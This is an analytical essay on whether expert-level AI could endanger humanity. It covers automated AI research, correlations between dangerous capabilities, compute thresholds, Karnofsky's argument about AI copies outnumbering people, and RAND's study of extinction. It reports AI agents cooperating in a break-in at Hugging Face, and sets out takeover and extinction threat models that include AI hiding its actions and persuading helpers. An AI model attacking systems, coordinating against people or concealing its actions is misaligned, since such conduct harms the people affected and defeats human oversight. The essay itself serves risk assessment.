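A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments. Large training runs take weeks or months, and a company has a limited number of chips to run them on. If a fifth of a project's time is spent on waiting that AI can't shorten, AI can make the project at most five times as fast.

OpenAI's records suggest that those chips are scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear. Running the agents also takes chips. By October OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, four times as much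 as in mid-August, and the heaviest users were using up to $23,000 worth, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

One reply is that better researchers get more out of the same chips. They can test an idea on a small model first, catch a bug before it ruins a long run, or drop an experiment unlikely to teach them anything. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the objection, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

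The objection is stronger over longer periods. Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models, and checking this eventually requires training a large model. Assuming that hardware stays fixed is too pessimistic over these periods, since companies keep buying chips, but chip factories take years to build however fast anyone writes software.

### Data

Models also need training data, and AI companies have already used much of the good text that people have written. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can make up new problems and a computer can check the answers, so the supply of useful practice is almost unlimited. There is no comparable supply of practice for judging whether a research direction is promising, because finding out may take months.

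Automated AI research could supply some dangerous capabilities more easily than others. Hacking resembles programming, since an attack on a test network either works or doesn't. But a model can't learn which laboratory procedures succeed without laboratory results, and it can't learn much about how to recruit an accomplice without evidence from real people. Faster AI research would not speed up experiments that have to wait for cells to grow. It could still help by making models learn more from existing data, as the best human scientists do.

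### Open-ended research

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds to the evidence from METR's judgement tasks that AI agents are worse at open-ended work. It reports that such research remains challenging for the strongest agents. The researchers describe this finding as tentative and plan to use a larger sample and newer models. They acknowledge that they are known for taking one side in the debate about recursive self-improvement, and they recruited some collaborators who didn't share their views.

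People could supply the judgement that the agents lack. If choosing what to study takes 10% of a researcher's time, and AI does the rest almost instantly, the researcher can get through about ten times as many projects. That would match Cotra's estimate even if the AI had no research taste. But most of those projects would probably be worse than the ones the researcher would have chosen first, and someone would have to understand ten times as many results. The company would make faster progress than before, but its pace would still depend on its people, and the feedback loop in Forethought's model would be incomplete.

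It is unclear how long AI will remain bad at open-ended research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. Mowshowitz now thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's results points to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. None of these forecasts deserves much confidence, because they extend recent trends to work that AI has so far done badly. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration in 2026, which is reason to be equally wary of assuming that AI will take many years to do open-ended research well.

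### Diminishing returns

Even a complete loop might slow down because the remaining ideas are too hard to find. This happens if r is below 1, and Forethought's range for r extends well below that. Past progress doesn't rule it out, because AI companies have been hiring more people and buying more chips the whole time. If ideas were getting harder to find, steady progress would require rapidly growing effort like this.

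This difficulty is the reason for the third step of Cotra's argument. She replies that AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. If better AI systems speed up researchers enough, the gains can more than offset the shortage of easy ideas, at least for a while. That will happen if r is above 1, and not otherwise. One year of doubled progress at one company can't settle whether it is, because people still did much of the work that year and the company's hardware was growing, so the model's assumptions didn't hold.

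Automated research can matter even if diminishing returns are strong. METR criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. A temporary acceleration that brought forward three years of progress could leave safety researchers, governments and vaccine makers with much less time to prepare.

### One capability instead of four

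If the loop works, the set of capabilities in premise 1 may shrink to AI research alone. A system at the level of the best human AI researchers, with enough chips and permission to use them, could lead to systems that can escape, design viruses and persuade people, even if it had none of those abilities itself at the start. Premise 2 would also become easier to defend, because top human performance would only have to be enough to start the loop.

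But the system that finally threatened humanity would probably be superintelligent, or close to it, so this route is a poor argument that AI can be an existential danger without superintelligence. It is still a reason to worry about systems that are far from superintelligent, because superintelligent ones could follow soon after.

In a more modest scenario, the loop runs for a while and then stalls. If a system is already excellent at hacking and planning and needs only to go from good to expert in a couple of other fields, a few doublings of software quality might be enough, even with r below 1. This scenario would support the original argument because it does not require superintelligence. However, better software would have to be able to supply the missing abilities. On the evidence so far, that is most plausible for hacking and least plausible for anything that needs new data from laboratories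 or people.

In either case, a developer can test each new model before using it to build the next, and stop if the results are bad. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. Faster progress makes such pauses more valuable, but it also means a developer that pauses falls further behind, because a rival may gain twice as much from each week. Outside checks also go out of date sooner. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and if its main estimate is right, the company's models improved in that time by as much as they used to in twenty-two.

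## Whether these capabilities rise with overall intelligence

Premise 4 of the argument is that dangerous capabilities tend to arrive together as AI models improve. If so, people would have little time to prepare for each one separately.

There are good reasons to expect the capabilities to rise together. A language model learns about chemistry and contract law from the same body of text, and a larger model trained on more text usually gets better at both. Dangerous tasks also use many of the same skills as useful ones. Breaking into a computer network takes planning, programming and the ability to recover from mistakes, and so does repairing one. People who do well on one test of mental ability also tend to do well on others, so it seems natural to expect the same of machines.

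### The general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they show no such tendency, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different tests of human mental ability at 0.45 to 0.50. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on different tests tend to rise together, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explained it.

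The simplest version of this idea for AI models is the one-factor model:

score = loading × general ability + remainder

Here both the score and general ability are measured in standard deviations from the average model. The loading, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly the test depends on general ability. The remainder covers everything else, such as special training for the task or luck. If the remainders are uncorrelated with general ability and with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that general ability explains.

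Suppose hacking has a loading of 0.9 on general ability, AI research 0.8 and persuasion 0.3 (these numbers are invented). Hacking would then correlate 0.72 with AI research but only 0.27 with persuasion. A model two standard deviations above average in general ability should be 1.8 standard deviations above average at hacking but only 0.6 at persuasion.

General ability explains 81% of the variation in hacking, 64% in AI research and 9% in persuasion, an average of about 51%. A study could therefore truthfully report that one factor explains about half of the variation in these skills, even though it explains little of the variation in persuasion. To assess a dangerous capability, researchers need to know how strongly that particular capability correlates with general ability, and they can't estimate that without testing the capability.

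A general factor is also only a summary of scores, and it need not correspond to anything inside the models. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether it does in people. Some think human general intelligence is a real mental capacity, while others think test scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

### How correlation changes the odds

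Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having each of four dangerous capabilities. If the four are independent, the chance that it has all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%, and the chance that it has at least one is 93.75%. If they are perfectly correlated, the model has either all four or none, so both chances are 50%.

Real correlations fall in between. The table adds two such cases, assuming that each ability follows a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation. A correlation of 0.73 is typical of ordinary benchmarks.

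| Correlation between each pair | Chance of all four | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.73 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The average model has two of the four capabilities in every row, and correlation only changes how they are spread among models. If a single capability is enough for a disaster, as virus design might be in the wrong hands, a higher correlation slightly reduces the danger because more models have none of the four. But it increases the danger if a disaster requires one system with all four. Even at a correlation of 0.73, only about 39% of the models that have at least one of the capabilities have all four.

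### Correlations across models up to 2024

Ilić and Gignac started with benchmark results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face and were left with 591 models after discarding near-duplicates. The 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in humans. An earlier study of 29 models found an average correlation of 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

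Part of the difference from humans probably comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were less varied than a good human intelligence test and did not cover spatial ability. Many were also very long, which makes scores more reliable and raises the correlations between them. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed about 100 public models and found that three factors together explained about 97% of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. The first was general ability, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Within a family of models, such as successive sizes of the same design, each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training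 raised these factors by about the same amount.

Neither study tested a dangerous capability. The nearest thing was a set of computer security questions, which Ilić and Gignac grouped with marketing questions in a score for miscellaneous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) came closer. It extracted a general score from 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and this score explained 70.8% of the variation in those results. It then compared the general score with the models' results on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge.

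| Test of hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures as negative because they count hazardous knowledge as bad for safety. The correlations are high; for comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests have a correlation of about 0.82. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, had a correlation of between −0.28 and −0.43 with the general score, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

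This is the best direct evidence that dangerous and general capabilities rise together, but these tests, like the Virology Capabilities Test, measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. Ren and colleagues also did not test persuasion, AI research or escape.

### The newest studies

Work since 2025 has used larger and more varied collections of results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses their method to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the index and the ratings models receive when users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

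Ho and colleagues say that no single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but the one they built works surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. However, they tested it on the same scores they had used to build the scale, and only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had a score at all. Claude and Gemini models were also clear exceptions. Claude models did better than the scale implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

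In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmark scores. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a model's score in one subject predicts its score in another almost as well as it predicts its score on a second test of the same subject.

Studies differ widely on how much of the variation the general factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models, with all ten benchmarks having loadings of at least 0.76. Krakauer found 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for benchmarks created since 2023.

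| Study | Sample | Variation the general factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 tests | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Newer benchmarks, including agent and video tasks | About 50% |

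The highest figure comes from the smallest set of tests and the lowest from the most varied set, which included understanding videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. Dangerous capabilities are even more varied. Persuading a technician has less in common with designing a virus than one written exam has with another, so 75% is probably too high for the four usual candidates. No published study measures all four in a large number of models and reports how they correlate.

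Shanghai AI Lab came closest to collecting the necessary data. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it ran 18 models on both general benchmarks and tests in seven areas of risk. Most of the models passed the lab's early warning line for persuasion, only some reasoning models passed the line for self-replication, and none passed the line for hacking. These differences partly reflect where the lab drew its lines, but we would also expect them if models reach the danger levels for different capabilities at different times.

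The general scores were uneven as well. QwQ-32b, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 70% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 30% without extended reasoning. But on a test of practical tasks that require tools and several steps, Claude solved 56% and QwQ-32b less than 9%. An evaluator who saw only the mathematics scores would have badly misjudged which model was more useful as an agent.

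### Date and computing power

These correlations could all be misleading because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Children with bigger feet know more words, but only because foot size and vocabulary both increase with age. Similarly, hacking and biology skills could be highly correlated across models only because both improve with the amount of computing power used in training.

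A partial correlation estimates how closely two skills are related among models with the same computing power. If r is the correlation between the skills, and a and b are their correlations with computing power, then

partial correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Suppose that two skills have a correlation of 0.90, and that each has a correlation of 0.93 with computing power. (These figures are invented.) The partial correlation is

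(0.90 − 0.93 × 0.93) ÷ (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.26

Across all models, one skill accounts for 81% of the variation in the other. After controlling for computing power, it accounts for only about 7% of the remaining variation.

Real models may not be very different from this example. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between computing power and general score in base models, which haven't yet been trained for conversation, and describe the result for chat models as similarly strong. If the correlation was the same for chat models, the formula gives a correlation between general score and hazardous knowledge, after accounting for computing power, of about 0.24 for cybersecurity, 0.07 for chemistry and slightly below zero for biology. This calculation is rough because they had computing power figures for only 21 of the chat models. But it suggests that models with more computing power knew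 more about everything, and that general score added little to what computing power already predicted about hazardous knowledge.

Krakauer's correction for release date had a much smaller effect, reducing the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the general factor's share from 90% to 77%. The general factor therefore isn't just a result of comparing old models with new ones. But companies release small and large models in the same month, so correcting for date doesn't remove those differences in computing power.

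Krakauer also found that the general factor explained less in recent models. Its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Models may be becoming more specialised, but the last group had only four models, and correlations usually fall when the models in a sample are of similar quality, because small differences between them then matter more. Across all the models together, the share stayed at around 90%.

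The role of computing power largely leaves premise 4 intact for someone who only wants to forecast the next generation of models. If more computing power improves both hacking and biology, and companies keep adding it, both will keep improving whether or not they have anything else in common. The role of computing power matters much more if developers want to change course. A high partial correlation would suggest that the skills depend on one another, so that a company would struggle to improve one without the other, while a low one would leave open the possibility of a model that is excellent at programming but very weak in virology.

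### Rising together without arriving together

Even a perfect correlation would not mean that capabilities reach a dangerous level at the same time. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

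Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model needs a capability of 3.0 to match the best human hackers and 4.1 to match the best virologists at planning laboratory work. The gap is 1.1 units, so models would reach the second level two years after the first, even if a single number determined every score exactly. If progress were twice as fast, the delay would be one year.

Correlations between benchmarks show how models compare with one another, but premise 2 is about how they compare with the best humans. A model can beat every other model at two tasks and still be far above human experts at one and far below them at the other. Something like this has happened in virology, where models surpassed specialists at answering questions long before they could write laboratory plans without critical errors.

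Premise 4 combines two claims. The first is that capabilities rise together, and the evidence for this is fairly strong for written tests but weak for most of the dangerous capabilities. The second is that they become dangerous at about the same time. The general factor provides almost no evidence for this, but fast progress does, because it shortens the delay between any two milestones.

### One ability or many investments

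In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each of them. The abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to build them.

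Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The best clue in Epoch AI's data is a second, much smaller factor, which reflects being good at agent tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models on this factor were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently hadn't made its models of the time exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence. The spending isn't conclusive either, since training on one specialised task may also help with others.

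If we live in the contingent world, dangerous capabilities will arrive together only if developers pay for all of them. They already pay for some. Companies openly want models that can do AI research, and the programming skills they sell are also useful for hacking. Drug companies want help with biology. The market for the ability to recruit an accomplice is much smaller, which may be one reason persuasiveness is only weakly linked to model size. Genome models, which have hardly any general ability, show that people can also pay for a dangerous capability on its own.

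If dangerous capabilities inherently rise with overall intelligence, keeping them out of useful models would be harder. However, a few good tests of general ability would give early warning of all of them at once.

### Hacking and Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it called a leap in the model's hacking skills. If hacking skills can leap ahead of other capabilities, the capabilities are less closely linked than the benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested Anthropic's claim by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, similar to Epoch's general capabilities index, and plotting the results by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead,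 with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

The leap was mostly in exploiting flaws, and it is less clear that the model was much better at finding them. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that wanted to check their software, so organisations were also looking much harder. In curl, a widely used program that people and AI tools had already examined thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

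AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. So even within hacking, skills don't all improve at the same rate.

However, Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview's hacking with a trend over time, not with the model's general ability. If the model was also seven months ahead in general ability, its hacking skill was what the correlation would predict. People disagreed about how far ahead its general ability was. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Ramez Naam compared the model's general score with those of models from all developers. He concluded that it was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, and that it looked like a jump mainly because earlier Claude models had been behind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned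 whether that analysis meant anything.

If Naam is right, hacking ability ran ahead of general ability, though perhaps by only a few months. That would be a problem for a policy that relied on general scores to predict hacking ability precisely, but evidence from one model can't show that the two no longer rise together. A gap of months would also leave little time for people who hope to prepare for the capabilities one by one.

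### Removing knowledge of biology

An experiment that avoids the problem with computing power more strongly challenges the idea that the capabilities are inseparable. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that the filtered models knew much less about such threats but did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The models were the same size, so differences in scale can't explain the result.

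The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Developers more often train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress dangerous knowledge, and people who have the weights can usually undo this with a modest amount of further training. The filtered models resisted such training for much longer, so filtering is especially attractive for developers who publish their weights.

This is good evidence that at least one kind of dangerous knowledge doesn't come automatically with general ability. But the models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and a much stronger model might work out some of what its training data left out. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. An agent with internet access might therefore recover much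 of what the filter removed.

Filtering would be harder to apply to the other capabilities. A developer can leave out a narrow part of biology without making the model noticeably worse for most customers. But hacking relies on a detailed understanding of how software works and fails, which programmers need too. Persuasion would be even harder to filter out, because arguments and stories are everywhere in human writing. Developers also want their models to be capable of AI research. So of the four usual candidates, virus design may be the only one that a company could remove without making its model much less useful.

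For the same reason, whether premise 4 holds depends partly on developers' choices. Models have gained biological knowledge along with everything else because developers trained them on nearly all the text they could get. If every developer filtered its data, the correlation between general ability and hazardous biological knowledge would weaken, and past figures would be a poor guide to future models. Models from any developers who didn't filter would still combine the two.

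### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Laws usually identify powerful AI models by how much computation their training took, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An executive order from President Biden, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

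These thresholds can identify dangerous models only if computing power rises with general ability and general ability rises with dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the case for using computing power anyway. Regulators can measure it, and because it requires large numbers of chips from a few suppliers, they can detect it and restrict access to it. They can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

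Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that combines the two approaches. Training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power would face strict oversight, including audits of the models and of the developer's security. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Computing power would serve as an "initial filter", and the decision to pause would depend on closer examination.

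An earlier version of the treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory described in TIME in late 2024, had no computing threshold. Countries would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to loss of control, and the safety institutes would decide when that was. Developers could continue if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a standard the Observatory took from nuclear reactors. No existing test could measure such a small risk, which may be why a threshold that regulators can calculate looked attractive.

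The disagreement about where to put the threshold shows how loosely computing power is related to danger. Proposals for international agreements set the first level of regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Any fixed number also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train an equally good model to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need about 10²⁴ in two years. Most proposals therefore include regular reviews, and some researchers want one every couple of months. Many thresholds also leave out the computing power a model uses after its initial training, including when it reasons at length about a problem, although this can make it much more capable.

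Tests of each dangerous capability don't rely on any of these correlations, so a hacking test will still catch a model that is good at hacking and bad at everything else. But such tests can only find the capabilities that somebody thought to test for. Scholefield and colleagues add that small changes in a question's wording can change the results considerably, and that AISI doesn't think its own tests can certify a model as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that passes a test of a dangerous capability isn't necessarily dangerous, but that one that fails is probably safe in that respect. Failing is evidence of safety only if the model was trying to pass.

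So it makes sense to use computing power to decide which general-purpose models to examine, and tests to decide what to do about them. A high threshold would be much less suitable for specialised models. The 2024 version of the treaty would have exempted "narrow" AI for purposes such as finding new medicines, because the treaty was meant to prevent loss of control of AI. That exemption is reasonable for a system that can't plan, but it does nothing about people who misuse a specialised biological model. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could miss such a model, while a general-purpose model with carefully filtered training data would exceed it despite having much less information about viruses.

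## Whether expert-level AI systems could overpower humanity

None of the best human hackers, virologists, persuaders or AI researchers has taken over the world. Anyone who holds that top human performance is enough (premise 2) therefore needs to explain why one AI system with all their skills, at the same level, would do better. They also need to explain why existing defences would fail (premise 5).

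Human experts haven't taken over the world partly because they can't copy themselves. A hacker who wanted to rule the world would have to find thousands of other skilled people with the same ambition, pay them, and trust them not to go to the police. Governments can assemble groups of that size, and some have dominated large parts of the world with only human experts. None has controlled the whole world, partly because other governments had experts too.

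### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The best-known case that human-level AI would be enough to overpower humanity is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks superintelligence could do this, but argues that systems no more capable than people could too, if they came to outnumber us and control more resources.

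Karnofsky imagines a single AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should be worried about such people even though they could never physically reach us.

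Karnofsky's argument is explicitly conditional on the premise that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reasons to other essays. He says little about how the systems would coordinate, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents managed to cooperate, which suggests he was right not to see coordination as a great obstacle. But some of the agents recognised the attack as unethical and left, so we can't assume that all copies will join in.

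The systems Karnofsky describes are also much broader than the ones in premise 1. They can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, with skills comparable to those of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders. That is general human-level AI, so his argument supports premise 2 only for systems that are competent at nearly everything. A population of AIs with a few expert skills and average ability elsewhere might still overpower humanity, because human societies also consist mostly of people who are average at most things. It would do much worse if it had serious gaps, such as an inability to carry out long projects, because every copy would have the same gaps.

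### Checking the arithmetic

The number of copies comes from a simple division:

copies running for a year = training computation ÷ (computation per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million

He rounds this to 300 million. It is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves.

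Both inputs are based on Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain and other biological systems. Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. His figure for training computation is about ten times what Cotra expected anyone to have available in 2036, the year in which he sets his example. Using the report's central figure for either input would cut the population to a tenth.

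| Training computation | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ (central running cost) | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ (central availability in 2036) | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

Karnofsky says that the report's central assumptions would imply more copies. This is consistent with the table, because the report's central estimate of the computation needed for training is much higher than 10³⁰, and human-level AI would then arrive later, when computers are more powerful. The formula oddly implies that the more computation human-level AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run on the first day. If researchers find a way to train it with much less computation, the initial population could be fairly small.

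At the 2021 price of roughly $1 for 10¹⁷ operations, the training run's 10³⁰ operations would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of what the world economy produces in a year. If the price halved every two and a half years, the cost would fall to about $160 billion by 2036, which a very large company or a government might be able to pay.

The estimate is too low in one respect, because it spreads the training computation over a year and a developer could train the model in less time. If training took four months, the same computers could then run about 950 million copies at once, for as long as they had electricity.

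### The same estimate for 2026

We can redo the estimate for a large AI company in 2026, but developers don't publish most of the necessary figures, so the inputs below are round assumptions:

- the company has a million AI chips
- each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed
- running a model uses 20% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data
- the company uses all its chips to run copies of one model

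The company then has 2 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, it could run 2 million copies at once.

His estimate of the computation needed to run each copy was based on a guess about the brain. We can base it instead on language models, which need about two operations per parameter in use for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. If a model uses 200 billion parameters at a time and produces 50 tokens per second, each copy needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, and the company could run 10 million copies.

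Between 2 and 10 million copies would be a large workforce, roughly the size of the US armed forces at the low end, but at most 0.2% of the world's working-age population. If the company's capacity doubled every year, it could run 300 million copies in five to seven years, slightly earlier than Karnofsky's date of 2036.

The copies would not all be equivalent to human workers, either. At 50 tokens per second they would write much faster than any person, but the best public models were unreliable on the longest tasks and worse on tasks that need judgement. The company also needs its chips for training and paying customers. Even in OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in only about three times as many workdays as people, far below the equivalent of thousands of AI workers per employee.

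On these assumptions, the numerical argument didn't yet hold for a single company in 2026. It depends on computing power and the abilities of each copy continuing to grow, and neither trend showed any sign of stopping.

### What more copies can't supply

A million copies of one expert are less useful than a million different experts. Suppose any one expert has a 5% chance of solving a problem. If 100 experts try and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If all 100 think in exactly the same way, it stays at 5%. Copies of a language model fall somewhere in between, because their answers involve some randomness and they can work from different information. But they share blind spots, and a defender who finds a way to trick or detect one copy can probably use it against all of them.

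Speed has limits too. With a fixed number of chips, a developer who runs each copy ten times as fast can run only a tenth as many copies. Neither more speed nor more copies helps much with work that has to wait for something physical, such as growing cells or building a factory.

AI systems can pass on skills much more easily than people can because they can be copied. A virologist needs a decade of education, and most of what they know is lost when they retire. If one AI system learned to do the same work, every copy could do it immediately. An AI that performs as well as the best human experts is therefore more dangerous than a person who does, even if the AI never has an idea that a human expert couldn't have had.

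### RAND's study of extinction

The most detailed public attempt to argue the other side is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical about the danger. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

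They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they ignored anything short of extinction, including the collapse of civilisation. They examined how an AI might exploit three threats that people often consider existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

| Threat | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world |
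| Pathogens | A plausible extinction threat, but an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Not an extinction threat from carbon dioxide, but possible in principle with far more potent gases made on an industrial scale |

The difficulty of causing human extinction lies mostly in killing the last fraction of a percent of people. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, whereas a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in two million. These figures somewhat overstate humanity's chances, since 800,000 evenly scattered survivors would mean only 100 in a city of a million, and they might struggle to find each other or grow food. But survivors would probably be clustered, because some islands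 and remote settlements would escape altogether. *Extinction of the human species* states more generally that a catastrophe must eliminate virtually all humans across very varied environments and leave any others unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
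- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because killing the survivors would require further action after society had begun to collapse

Only persuasion and the ability to survive without people are capabilities in the sense used here. The objective is a propensity, and control over physical systems is a form of access, though a capable system might be able to obtain it. Persuasion is on the usual list of four dangerous capabilities. The main lists omit the ability to survive without people, which Vermeer's team considers indispensable. An expert-level system in today's economy would lack that ability.

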